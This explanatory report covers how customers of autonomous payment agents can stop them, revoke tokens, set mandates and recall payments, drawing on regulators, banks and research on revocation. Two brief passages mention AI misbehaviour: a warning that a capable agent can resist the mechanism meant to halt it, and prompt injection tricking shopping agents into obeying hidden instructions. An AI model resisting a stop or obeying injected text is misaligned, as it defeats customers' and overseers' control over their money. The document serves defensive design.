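# Kill switches, permission changes and dispute routes for customers of autonomous financial agents

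## What is an autonomous financial agent, and who stands behind it?

An autonomous financial agent is an AI system that carries out financial actions for a customer within limits set beforehand, without asking the customer to approve each one. It might pay household bills, move spare cash into a savings account with a better rate, or buy shares when they fall to a chosen price. The company that supplies it, the agent provider, may be a bank, a financial technology firm or a general technology company. The customer gives the agent a mandate, which is a recorded authority with a scope, limits, a duration and a way to withdraw it. Because the agent acts while the customer is asleep or at work, the customer needs a way to stop it, change what it may do and contest what it has already done.

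A chatbot that explains a savings account is not an autonomous financial agent, because no money moves until the customer acts on the answer. But it can easily become one. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a consumer who starts by asking an AI application about a product and ends up with the same application comparing options and completing steps within parameters the consumer has set. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

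Older kinds of automation also act without asking. A standing order is an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed sum to a named payee on fixed dates, all set by the customer in advance. An agent that pays bills has to read each bill and work out the payee and the amount itself, so it can make mistakes that a standing order cannot. A robo-adviser is closer to an agent. It is an online investment service that puts a customer's money in a portfolio after a questionnaire and rebalances it from time to time, usually by rules that one firm wrote and tested. An agent may choose its own steps and act across several companies. Mills's test for a genuine agent is whether the system decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. He adds that the word "agentic" now also appears on rules-based workflows with little autonomy, so a product's label is a poor guide to what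 it can do with an account.

### Five roles for the person

Mills sorts AI systems by what the human still has to do, on a scale adapted from work by Feng and colleagues. The examples in the table are from Mills.

| Role of the person | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI helps on demand with a defined task | Summarising product terms |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Comparing savings products, with the user refining the search |
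| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Building a plan to switch products and asking for preferences |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the person signs off key steps | Preparing an application or a transfer for approval |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within set limits and the person monitors outcomes | Carrying out approved actions and logging them for review |

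An operator, a collaborator or a consultant can ignore what the AI produces, so bad guidance can do harm only through what the person then does. An approver has given the AI some access to the account and signs off key steps, but smaller steps run on permissions granted earlier, and the protection is only as good as those permissions. An observer learns of a mistake after it has happened. Being able to stop the agent, change its permissions and dispute its actions matters most to approvers and observers, because the agent can do damage before they have decided anything about a particular payment.

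Redress, meaning whatever puts things right for the customer, is also harder for an observer to get. An approver can point to the moment they signed off a transfer or refused to. An observer agreed to a set of boundaries, perhaps months ago, so a dispute about a payment becomes a dispute about what those boundaries allowed. For this reason, Mills lists consent, accountability, auditability and redress as the deeper risks of the observer role. In the strict sense used here, the observer's system is an autonomous financial agent throughout, while the approver's is one only for the steps it takes between sign-offs.

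Mills expects consumers to act mostly as consultants and approvers, and rarely as observers. He expects firms to allow more automation where a task is routine and easy to reverse. Technical limits are loosening, however. He cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of software task that leading models could complete on their own, based on how long a person would need. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Both figures are for tasks the models completed about half the time, a success rate far below what anyone would accept from an agent that pays bills.

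### The parties to a payment

In an agent's payment, the customer owns the money and gives the mandate. The agent provider runs the service that turns the mandate into payment instructions. The provider often rents the underlying AI model from a model developer, a company the customer may never have dealt with. The agent also needs a credential, which is the token, key or card number that lets it act on the customer's account.

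The customer's bank holds the money and decides whether to release it. In a card payment, this bank is called the issuer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the banks and sets the rules for its cards. For bank transfers, a payment system does the same job, and in Britain this is usually Faster Payments. The merchant, or whoever else is due the money, has its own bank, which is called the acquirer when a merchant is paid by card.

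Even a small purchase can involve most of these companies. On 2 March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent (Santander, 2026). The agent acted within predefined limits and permissions. Santander processed the transaction on its live payments infrastructure, Mastercard supplied its Agent Pay service, and PayOS handled the orchestration. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, according to LBC's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent*.

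One company can play several of these roles. A bank that offers its own agent is both the bank and the agent provider, so the customer has one firm to call. By contrast, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers in the United States connect their own agents and have them trade by set criteria. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card. Mills expects more people to build their own agents this way. When they do, the platform, the model developer and the card issuer may each supply a part, with only the customer putting the parts together.

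### How a payment moves

The first of a card payment's three stages is authorisation. The agent enters the card credential at the merchant's checkout, and the merchant sends a request through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the funds or credit are available and that nothing looks like fraud, then approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds. If the issuer approves, it sets the money aside, but no money has yet passed between the banks.

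Clearing follows, often at the end of the day or when the goods ship. The merchant submits the final amount, and the network passes the details to the issuer and works out what each bank owes. In settlement, the banks pay one another and the acquirer pays the merchant, typically a day or more after the purchase.

A bank transfer runs in a different order. The agent sends an instruction to the customer's bank, which checks the credential and the balance and sends the payment through the payment system. The payee's bank accepts the payment and credits the payee. With Faster Payments this usually takes seconds, at any hour. The banks settle with each other afterwards, so the payee may already have spent the money by then.

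A payment is in flight when the bank or the agent has sent it for processing but does not yet know the result. Finality is the point after which the person who ordered a payment can no longer recall it, and an instant transfer reaches that point almost immediately. This complicates the idea of automating whatever is routine and easy to reverse, because some payments are routine but hard to reverse, such as a gas bill paid by instant transfer.

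The word "authorise" also has two meanings, and much of the later trouble comes from the difference between them. A bank authorises a transaction by approving the request, while a customer authorises a payment by consenting to it. The bank ordinarily checks the credential and the balance and looks for signs of fraud. An agent that has misread a bill can pass all these checks, because its credential is genuine and the account holds enough money.

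### What is in use in late 2026

British financial firms use agents widely but seldom let them make payments. The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of 196 responding firms, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of agent. About 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

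The 46% figure overstates how common autonomous financial agents are, because the agents were most commonly used for office productivity and coding. Automated communication with customers stood at 16%, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. The figure for initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes was at most 9%, even with planned deployments included. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) attributes the gap to firms' reluctance to hand over high-impact decisions.

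Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these results describe only the firms that took part. A larger limitation for customers is that the survey covers agents deployed by financial firms, while a bank that has no payment agent may still receive instructions from a customer's own agent. The FCA evidently expects this, since in November it asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. There is probably some demand, because one in five UK adults in Mills's survey said they would use AI that acts on preset instructions or goals.

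Several banks in mainland Europe completed their first agent-initiated transactions in 2026. Santander described its March payment as a pilot in a controlled environment, not a commercial rollout. In June, Mastercard (2026) announced another European first, a payment "in production" between an ING cardholder and a merchant in the Netherlands. CaixaBank (2026) reported its first agent-initiated transaction in July, with Visa and real card data. Banco Sabadell followed in October, according to Economía Digital's *Banco Sabadell ejecuta por primera vez pagos de clientes con inteligencia artificial* (2026). PYMNTS's *Santander’s Getnet Plugs Merchants Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in June that Santander's payments platform, Getnet, now lets merchants accept payments that agents initiate.

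Reported volumes are much larger in China. In February the Chinese payment company Alipay (2026) announced that its AI Pay service had handled more than 120 million transactions in a week. By 26 May Alipay (2026) put the total to date at 300 million and said that the service had passed 100 million users in February. That one week therefore accounts for about 40% of all transactions up to late May, so it is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate. The totals also do not measure unsupervised payment. In Alipay's leading example, a person chats with Alibaba's Qwen app to order food or a drink, so the person asked for that purchase at the time.

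Later products fit the definition better. The journalist 李 (2026), in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*, reported in September that purchasing tasks given to agents on Alipay had grown about sevenfold in five months. Alipay had also announced that users could authorise an agent to reorder goods at fixed intervals, to buy when a price falls below a target, or to order when an item comes back into stock. In each case the customer decides once and the agent buys later. Alipay's checks are meant to cover the agent's identity, the intention behind the purchase and the limits of the agent's authority. The system asks the user to confirm a doubtful payment and refuses one that clearly exceeds that authority. If they work as described, these checks narrow the gap between a bank's approval and a customer's consent.

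### Three controls and a misread bill

Suppose a customer has £6,000 in an account and lets an agent pay bills from it, up to £200 per payment and £800 per month. At 22:00, the agent misreads a bill and starts sending £180 to the wrong payee every ten minutes.

Each payment is under the £200 limit, so that limit doesn't stop any of them, but the monthly limit might. If none of the monthly limit has been used and a system other than the agent enforces it, four payments go out between 22:00 and 22:30, the fifth fails, and the customer loses £720. If the limit exists only as an instruction to the agent, the customer is relying on the system that misread the bill to keep track of the total. If it fails to do that too, the 33rd payment goes out at 03:20 and leaves £60 in the account.

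If the customer notices at 22:15 that £360 has gone, the first control to use is a kill switch, which stops the agent from taking any further action. It limits further loss, and the customer can use it without knowing what went wrong, which they usually won't at that point. A permission change alters the agent's mandate, for instance by requiring approval for any payee the customer has not paid before. This prevents a repeat, whereas an agent restarted the next morning without it may well read the same bill the same way. Neither control recovers the £360, so the customer also needs a dispute route, which sets out the steps from a first report to, if necessary, a decision by an independent body.

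Each control is weaker without the others. If a customer disputes the payments but leaves the agent running, it spends another £180 every ten minutes that the claim doesn't cover. If the customer goes to change the permissions without first stopping the agent, they have to diagnose the fault while money is still leaving the account. The dispute also depends on records from the other two steps. The time of the stop separates payments made under the mandate from any made after the customer had tried to end it. The new permissions must not overwrite the old ones, because the dispute will be about what the agent was allowed to do at 22:00.

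## What has to happen for a stop button to work?

A kill switch has worked when no more payments can be made under the authority the customer gave the agent. Pressing the button requests this but does not guarantee it. Even if the running program halts at once, a timer could still trigger a payment, another agent could make one, or a stored card number could be charged, because none of these depends on that program.

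### What a stop has to reach

The running agent is the easiest part to halt. Stopping it prevents new decisions but doesn't cancel what it has already arranged. An agent that set up an electricity payment for the 28th may have left a scheduled task on the provider's server or a future-dated payment at the bank, and either can go through without the agent running.

Agents also pass work to sub-agents, other AI agents that do part of a job. One might read bills while another compares energy tariffs, possibly on different companies' computers. A sub-agent may hold its own token for the account, and an online shop may have stored the card. Ordering a new card does not always prevent the shop from charging the customer, because card networks run services that send the new number to merchants that stored the old one. Payments already in progress are the hardest to stop, because nothing done to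 the agent recalls them.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an operator gets confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the local program exit, which is everything a stop button normally does. A purchase can still follow, because the agent had already queued a message and made a reservation with a supplier, and a remote worker can turn that reservation into an order. In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task or cutting off authority at its source still let through an action scheduled earlier. The service receiving the action rejected it when the operator also placed a block there.

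The procedure works in a fixed order. It first prevents anyone from issuing new authority, since otherwise the agent could create new tasks while the operator was closing old ones. It then blocks each service that could carry out an action and accounts for every action already under way. The result can be that no further action is possible, that some action still is, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A supplier's failure to respond never counts as success. A banking app that shows "stopped" as soon as the customer taps the button has skipped most of these steps.

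### Pause, revocation and reversal

A pause leaves the mandate in place so the customer can restart the agent. Revocation withdraws the mandate or the credentials that carry it. Only reversal brings money back, and it usually requires a new payment in the opposite direction, often with the payee's agreement.

Restarting an agent after a pause can repeat an action it has already completed. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source toolkits for building agents. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of one toolkit, LangGraph, an action completed just before a pause for approval ran again when the work resumed. If that action were a bill payment, the customer would pay twice. Three other toolkits kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it.

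Revoking one customer's authority can also stop work that another customer authorized. Suppose a couple share a bill-paying sub-agent, and each has given it authority over a separate account. If one partner revokes and the provider deletes the sub-agent, the other partner's bills go unpaid. If the provider leaves it running unchanged, it may keep using the authority that was revoked. Zhu and Wang propose explicitly moving the shared sub-agent onto the remaining authority and letting it continue only on that basis.

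### Why the stop belongs at the bank or payment service

The simplest kill switch is a message telling the agent to stop. Khan's tests involved no AI model, so they show why such a message is weak even when the agent does not resist. Each test was a minimal program with a control and a logged action, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

Five of the six toolkits can ask a person to approve an action before it runs. All five held that action but carried out others in the same step while the person was still deciding. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause, while all 363 that depended on the approval waited for it. Cancellation failed in some form in all six toolkits, typically because a tool running in a separate thread finished its work after the user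 had seen the run cancelled.

How often this would hurt a customer is less clear. In tests with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, but on more realistic customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time, so the leak did not occur. Some controls are also limited by design. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to one another, has no command to cancel every task and does not guarantee that cancelling a single task will succeed.

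AI models do not always comply with an instruction to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that a capable agent can work against the mechanism meant to halt it.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the agent that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, refuses them after a cancellation and removes duplicates on restart. Provided no action could bypass it, the gate blocked every failure Khan had measured, and it added about a millisecond per action. For payments, the customer's bank or payment service can be that gate. It can refuse a credential whatever the agent is doing, without knowing whether the problem is a misread bill, a software fault or an agent that ignores instructions.

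Card payments suit this arrangement. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains, point out that Mastercard's Agent Pay needs a separate authorisation for each interaction. They count this as a drawback for agents making many tiny payments, but it helps a customer trying to stop an agent, because each authorisation gives the issuer another chance to refuse. However, an issuer can refuse only the payments that reach it. Stopping an agent that has a credit card from one company, access to a current account at another and a cryptocurrency wallet takes three refusals.

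### How a revocation reaches a payment

Many services that connect an agent to an account use OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a person without their password. The account provider issues an access token, which the agent sends with each instruction. The provider often also issues a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. To revoke the agent's access, the customer's app asks the issuing server to withdraw both tokens. The server can immediately stop issuing the agent new access tokens, but the payment system may still accept the old one until the revocation reaches it.

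How quickly a revoked token stops working depends on how the payment system learns of the revocation. If the system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it never contacts the issuing server, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two alternatives. Tokens can last about five minutes, so the agent must refresh them often and loses access when a refresh fails. Or the payment system can ask a live service whether the token is still valid, which removes most of the wait but adds a network call to every payment. The paper treats the extra call as worthwhile in most cases. That seems reasonable for household bills, where an extra fraction of a second is unlikely to matter.

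A live check loses its value if the payment system saves the answer. If a bank caches "this agent may pay" for ten minutes, the agent may be able to keep paying for up to ten minutes after the customer's screen shows it as disconnected. The check also has to come late enough in the payment process. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested Kafka, software that passes messages between computer systems. Even after every server had applied a revocation, a request approved earlier could still write data. Santos-Grueiro's fix blocks new use of the old permission and delays the confirmation until earlier requests have finished. A bank could do the same by refusing new instructions at once and showing "stopped" only after it had dealt with those already past the check.

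### Sub-agents and the cascade

Revoking the main agent's token may not revoke the tokens it has obtained for its sub-agents. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another does not require a lasting link between the two, so whether a revocation spreads depends on how each company has built its system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) called revocation a largely unsolved problem when agents pass on tokens that services check offline, because there was no clear and immediate way to communicate a revocation down the chain.

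The payment system can trace each token back to its parent and check the whole chain. This catches a revocation at any level, but takes longer as the chain grows. Another option is to keep a record of each agent's descendants. In *xChk* (2026), an identity system for agents, deleting a parent agent starts a search through its descendants and revokes each one along with its keys. This works when the system has a record of every descendant, but it can't revoke a token that an outside company issued separately.

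*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a revocation cascade that works across companies. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent to a responsible person or company, and participating organisations would check an agent's authority before each act. A central control service would revoke the main agent's credential and send the revocation to those organisations. All credentials derived from the main agent's credential would then become invalid, so no one would have to stop the sub-agents individually. An organisation that missed the message would stop accepting the credential when it expired, so the longest possible delay would be the credential's validity period.

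AULA would also record when the agent's authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, so the customer could see the gap. The gap matters for liability because a customer may remain bound to a company that dealt with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The design is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among its open questions. AULA would do little to stop a company outside the scheme from continuing to accept the old token.

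Limiting how many times a credential can be used helps when revocation might cascade slowly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that allow only a set number of operations, because an agent can do a lot quickly before a token expires. A credential valid for two payments would cap the loss from the misread bill at £360, however long revocation took.

### What the delay costs

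In the misread bill example, £180 leaves every ten minutes from 22:00. The alert takes 12 minutes to reach the customer, who needs another 5 to find the switch and presses it at 22:17. The old token works for another 15 minutes, until 22:32, so payments leave at 22:00, 22:10, 22:20 and 22:30, and the customer loses £720.

An agent that pays every *i* minutes and loses its authority *D* minutes after the first payment makes 1 + *D*/*i* payments, with *D*/*i* rounded down. *D* is the sum of the alert time, the time spent finding the switch and the remaining life of the token. Changing one delay at a time gives these results.

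| Arrangement | Authority ends | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old token lasts 15 more minutes | 22:32 | 4 | £720 |
| Old token lasts 5 more minutes | 22:22 | 3 | £540 |
| Live check on every payment | 22:17 | 2 | £360 |
| Live check, with the alert after 2 minutes | 22:07 | 1 | £180 |

If the bank enforces the customer's £800 monthly limit, the switch saves nothing with the slow token, because the limit already caps the loss at £720. Without an enforced limit, even the slow stop is valuable, because the agent would otherwise have taken £5,940. Live checks save £360 with the limit and £5,580 without it.

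These figures assume that the agent sends each payment when it is due. If it had scheduled all the payments with the bank at 22:00, revoking the token would stop none of them. The bank would have to find and cancel each payment the agent had scheduled with that token.

### Can anything more be paid, and what was paid?

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) examines what a payment service must do before it can truthfully report that everything has stopped. In its example, a travel business uses agents to book a flight and a hotel. The hotel agent requests a $200 payment, which the business's payment service authorises and sends to a payment provider. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider, or it may have gone through and the reply was lost.

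An operator now needs to know whether any further payment can happen under authority given earlier, and which payments have already happened. The operator may be able to answer one question but not the other. For example, if the provider has paid the hotel but the reply is missing, no further payment can happen, but the business still doesn't know where its $200 is.

Nandi and colleagues give the payment service three rules.

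1. Record before granting. The service enters each payment in a permanent journal before giving it authority to go ahead.
2. Fence admission. A stop closes the journal to new entries and blocks new grants of authority. The service handles recording, granting and closing in strict sequence, so no payment can slip in between them.
3. Discharge and report. The service tracks each payment until it has completed or the provider has permanently removed its authority, then obtains a truthful outcome for every journal entry. A timeout, a stopped agent or a request to cancel is not enough.

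Those rules imply that every payment that has happened or still could is in the journal. Let *J* be the set of payments recorded in the journal, *R* the set that can still happen and *E* the set that have happened. All three start empty. A payment can enter *R* only if it is already in *J*. Delivery moves it from *R* to *E*, and cancellation removes it from *R*. Therefore *R* ∪ *E* ⊆ *J*.

After the fence closes, nothing can enter *J* or *R*. Once *R* is empty, it stays empty and *E* never changes again, so no more payments can be made. If the service then has a truthful outcome for every entry in *J*, the payments that happened are exactly those with the outcome "paid". Nandi and colleagues wrote the argument in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. They also removed eight premises, one at a time, and Lean rejected the proof each time.

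The result depends on five assumptions. Agents can only send requests and cannot reach the service's keys or journal. Every route that could make a payment passes through the service. The journal survives crashes and keeps its entries in order. The provider reports outcomes truthfully, and a payment it marks as finished cannot become active again. Anyone auditing the result receives the complete journal and truthful outcomes.

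The assumption that every payment route runs through the service is the hardest to meet, and the service can't detect from its own records when it fails. Nandi and colleagues compared two histories with identical records, one of which also contained a payment made outside the service. No check confined to those records could tell the two histories apart. A household agent with cards and accounts at several companies violates this assumption from the start. A single bank comes closer to meeting it for a single account, since every debit has to pass through that bank.

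They also built a working service and tested it against a simulated provider. In 864 combinations of event order, lost replies and restarts, it resolved 768 and correctly left 96 open. In 84 runs with several workers competing, it resolved 66 and left 18 open. An earlier version produced six false conflicts because one worker applied an old status reading after another had recorded the final result. The fix combines each reading and its journal update into a single operation, but a slow provider can then delay other updates.

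In the tests with scripted clients, retrying a request or rechecking the stored status never led to a second payment, but it also gave the client no new information. Only clients that triggered a fresh enquiry to the provider could resolve an uncertain payment. So a customer who keeps refreshing a banking app learns nothing new if the app only reloads its own records.

The theorem covers one payment per record through one service. It does not cover partial payments, refunds, total amounts or multiple providers, and the main tests did not use a live provider. It does give the bank precise wording for the misread bill. At 22:17, the bank could tell the customer that it will accept no new payments from the agent, that two payments have gone out, and whether any others are unresolved.

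### When the customer can still recall a payment

Revoking the agent's access affects later instructions, but recalling an instruction already given is a separate legal matter. In Britain, regulation 83 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) sets the deadlines for doing so. EU countries have similar rules because the British regulations implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive.

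| Payment | When the customer's own right to recall ends |
|---|---|
| Transfer ordered directly from the bank | When the bank receives the order |
| Transfer through a payment initiation provider | When the customer consents to that provider starting the payment |
| Future-dated transfer | At the end of the business day before the agreed date |
| Direct debit | At the end of the business day before the debit |
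| Card payment through a merchant | When the customer consents to the merchant |

After the deadline, a payment can be recalled only if the bank and any initiation provider involved agree. For direct debits and payments made through a merchant, the payee must agree too. The bank may charge for a recall if the contract allows it. Someone who stops an agent late in the evening can miss the deadline for cancelling a dated payment. A transfer dated for Monday normally has to be cancelled by the end of Friday, so stopping the agent on Saturday may be too late even though the money has not moved.

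A payment initiation provider is a regulated company that sends instructions to a customer's bank, and an agent provider may be one or use one. Under the rule in its row of the table, if consent means the mandate the customer gave months ago, the right to recall tonight's payment may have ended before the agent chose the payee. Regulation 67 helps by letting a customer withdraw consent to a series of payments, so that future ones no longer count as authorised. But its drafters in 2017 did not have in mind an agent that decides for itself which payments belong to the series.

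Instant transfers leave almost no time for recall. EU rules give banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros, so the money has normally reached the payee before the customer reads an alert, whatever legal rights the customer has to revoke the payment.

Cards allow a little more time because the merchant can cancel the authorisation before clearing, which releases the money the issuer has set aside. The cardholder cannot withdraw the purchase alone. Blocking the card stops new authorisations, but the merchant may still collect on an earlier one. The cardholder can later dispute the payment, and a chargeback can reverse it.

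A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Its owner can give an agent a spending allowance, which the token's software enforces. Zhang and colleagues also describe permissions that the owner signs in advance and another company later submits to the blockchain. Switching off the agent cancels neither the allowance nor the signed permissions. To withdraw the allowance, the owner must send a blockchain transaction, which takes effect only once the network includes it. Once a direct payment is on the chain, no bank can recall it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but this does not return them to the payer.

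The EU is also making it easier to withdraw access. Under its new Payment Services Regulation, banks would have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given outside providers. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reported on 4 December that a parliamentary committee had approved the text by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament's vote was due around 14 December, and the open banking changes would apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Each dashboard would cover only the customer's permissions at that bank, not those at other banks or in a cryptocurrency wallet.

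### What stopping can cost, and what a safe stop looks like

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the agent pays the rent, freezing it the evening before rent day means a missed payment. If it is moving savings between banks, the money may sit in an account that pays no interest. An investment agent may have sold one fund and not yet bought its replacement, or may be the only thing managing a position that can lose more each hour. Perez compares such cases to chemical plants, which operators have to shut down in sequence because an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent.

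False alarms cost little for some tasks and a lot for others. If a wrongful stop delays a bill and leads to a £12 late fee, 15 such mistakes would cost as much as one £180 payment to a stranger. But if the stop causes a missed premium and the customer's home insurance lapses, the loss could be far larger than the payment they were worried about. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold certain payments for longer when they suspect fraud, and Better Regulation's *Amendment of the Payment Services Regulations 2017* shows that the same change dealt with liability for charges and interest caused by the hold. That rule does not cover a customer who stops an agent over a misread bill.

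The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop control that halts them "in a safe state", but does not define that state. In finance, the Act's high-risk list mainly covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so an agent that only pays bills would not normally be on it. Its provider therefore has to decide what "stopped" means, and the designs below are the main options.

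| Stopped state | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Only payments set up outside the agent | Bills that only the agent pays go unpaid |
| Approval for everything | Payments the customer signs off one by one | Nothing happens while the customer is asleep or away |
| Essentials only | Fixed payees and amounts chosen beforehand | A mistake in the list keeps recurring |
| Finish and stop | Tasks begun before the stop | The faulty task may be the one that finishes |

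For ordinary bills, a full freeze with a separate list of essential payments looks safest. The bank should make those payments by standing order or direct debit, so that paying the rent doesn't depend on an agent the customer no longer trusts. Finishing existing tasks makes more sense for investments, because a half-completed trade can be worse than no trade, but a person or an independent system should decide which tasks to finish. AULA allows for something similar by narrowing an agent's scope when ending all its authority would cause a large loss.

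A stopped agent can also tie up money. In the travel example, *TrustBound* keeps a $300 allowance reserved after a stop if an agent has already claimed it, because some of the money may be in the process of being paid. Releasing it at once would let another agent spend the same money. An app should show reserved money separately from payments so that customers don't mistake it for a payment and dispute it.

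Restarting needs rules as well. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping, none of which fully explained when operation could resume. In the case of the misread bill, the bank should at least resolve the status of every earlier payment before it accepts new ones. Otherwise the restarted agent may pay the correct company while the customer is still trying to recover the first payment from the wrong one.

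### Kill switches in financial trading

Trading firms faced these problems earlier. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up positions that cost it about $460 million. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers. This activated the old code there too and made the losses worse.

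The US already had a rule on such controls. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. The broker itself must control these checks. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank of England is exploring kill switches that could halt trading if AI models go wrong.

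Placing the control outside the program carries over well from trading to household agents, but much of the rest does not. A trading kill switch cancels orders that are still waiting for a match, whereas an instant payment leaves almost no time to cancel it. Trading firms employ people to watch their systems, and the EU standards call for alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, compared with 12 minutes in the household example. The consequences of stopping also differ, since a firm that stops trading for an hour may lose business or be left holding shares it doesn't want, while a household that stops its agent may also stop its rent payment.

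## How can a customer set and change what an agent may do?

Stopping an agent altogether is a drastic response to one misread bill. If the customer could instead have the bank hold any payment to a new payee, the company paid by mistake would get no more money and the rent would still be paid. For this to work, the agent's mandate needs separate terms that the customer can change one at a time, and a bank or payment service must check each payment against them.

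### What belongs in a mandate

An agent can try to follow the instruction "Pay my usual bills and don't spend too much", but a bank can't enforce it because there is no simple way to check what counts as "usual" or "too much". A mandate has to express the same wish in terms that a payment system can test. A mandate for the household agent in the earlier example might look like this.

| Field | Example |
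|---|---|
| Actions | Pay household bills, but never borrow, invest or open an account |
| Payees | Five named companies, each with its account number |
| Amount per payment | Up to £200 |
| Amount per period | Up to £800 in any 30 days |
| Expiry | Six months after the customer signs |
| Approval needed | Any new payee, and any bill 25% above the previous one |
| Onward delegation | Sub-agents may read bills but not pay them |
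| Withdrawal | In the banking app or by phone, with immediate effect |

The payee list is the main protection against the misread bill. If the wrong company isn't on the list, the agent can't pay it without the customer's approval, whereas the amount limits alone would allow the £720 payment. The amount limits matter more when the agent gets the payee right but the sum wrong.

The period that a spending cap covers needs a careful definition. Suppose the cap is £800 per calendar month and a fault starts at 22:00 on the 31st. The agent makes four payments totalling £720 before the cap stops it. The cap resets at midnight and the agent makes four more, so the customer loses £1,440 in one night. If the cap applied to any 30-day period instead, the loss would stay at £720.

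Delegation can also multiply a limit. If the agent can give each of three sub-agents its own £800 allowance, the household's real limit is £2,400 plus whatever the main agent spends. Sub-agents should either draw on the same £800 or have no power to pay.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol expresses limits

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the customer's authority into two mandates. A checkout mandate lists what the agent may buy and from whom, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the spending, and the company that supplies the customer's payment credential, such as a digital wallet provider, checks it. The card network may check the payment mandate too.

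When the customer won't be present for the purchase, both mandates start "open", meaning they contain conditions but no particular transaction. The customer approves the conditions. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in the details and signs a "closed" version with its own key. The companies involved then compare the closed version with the open one.

An open payment mandate can restrict the payees, the cards or accounts, the size of each payment, the total budget and the dates. It can also limit how often AP2 payments are made, for example to one a month for at most 12 months. The monthly limit would reduce the loss from a misread bill to £180, even if the wrong company were on the payee list, because the second payment at 22:10 would come too soon after the first.

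Ordinary code has to make these checks, without a language model. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message trick an AI model into obeying them. They therefore treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If a company doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat that condition as failed.

The agent drafts the mandate, and this is the weak point. It turns the customer's request into conditions, which a separate screen running ordinary code displays for the customer to approve with a fingerprint or similar check. If the customer asked for a limit of £80 and the agent wrote £800, every later check would enforce £800, so the only safeguard is the customer reading that screen and noticing the error.

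AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its worked examples last one hour. An hour may be enough for buying shoes, but an agent that pays bills needs authority for months, so its other limits have to be tighter.

### Tokens, bank consents and wallets

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol authorises one purchase at a time. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment company issues a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* adds that the token is also limited to a specific merchant and checkout session, such as up to $100 at one shop. The payment company Adyen lists "one_time" as the reason for the token's allowance.

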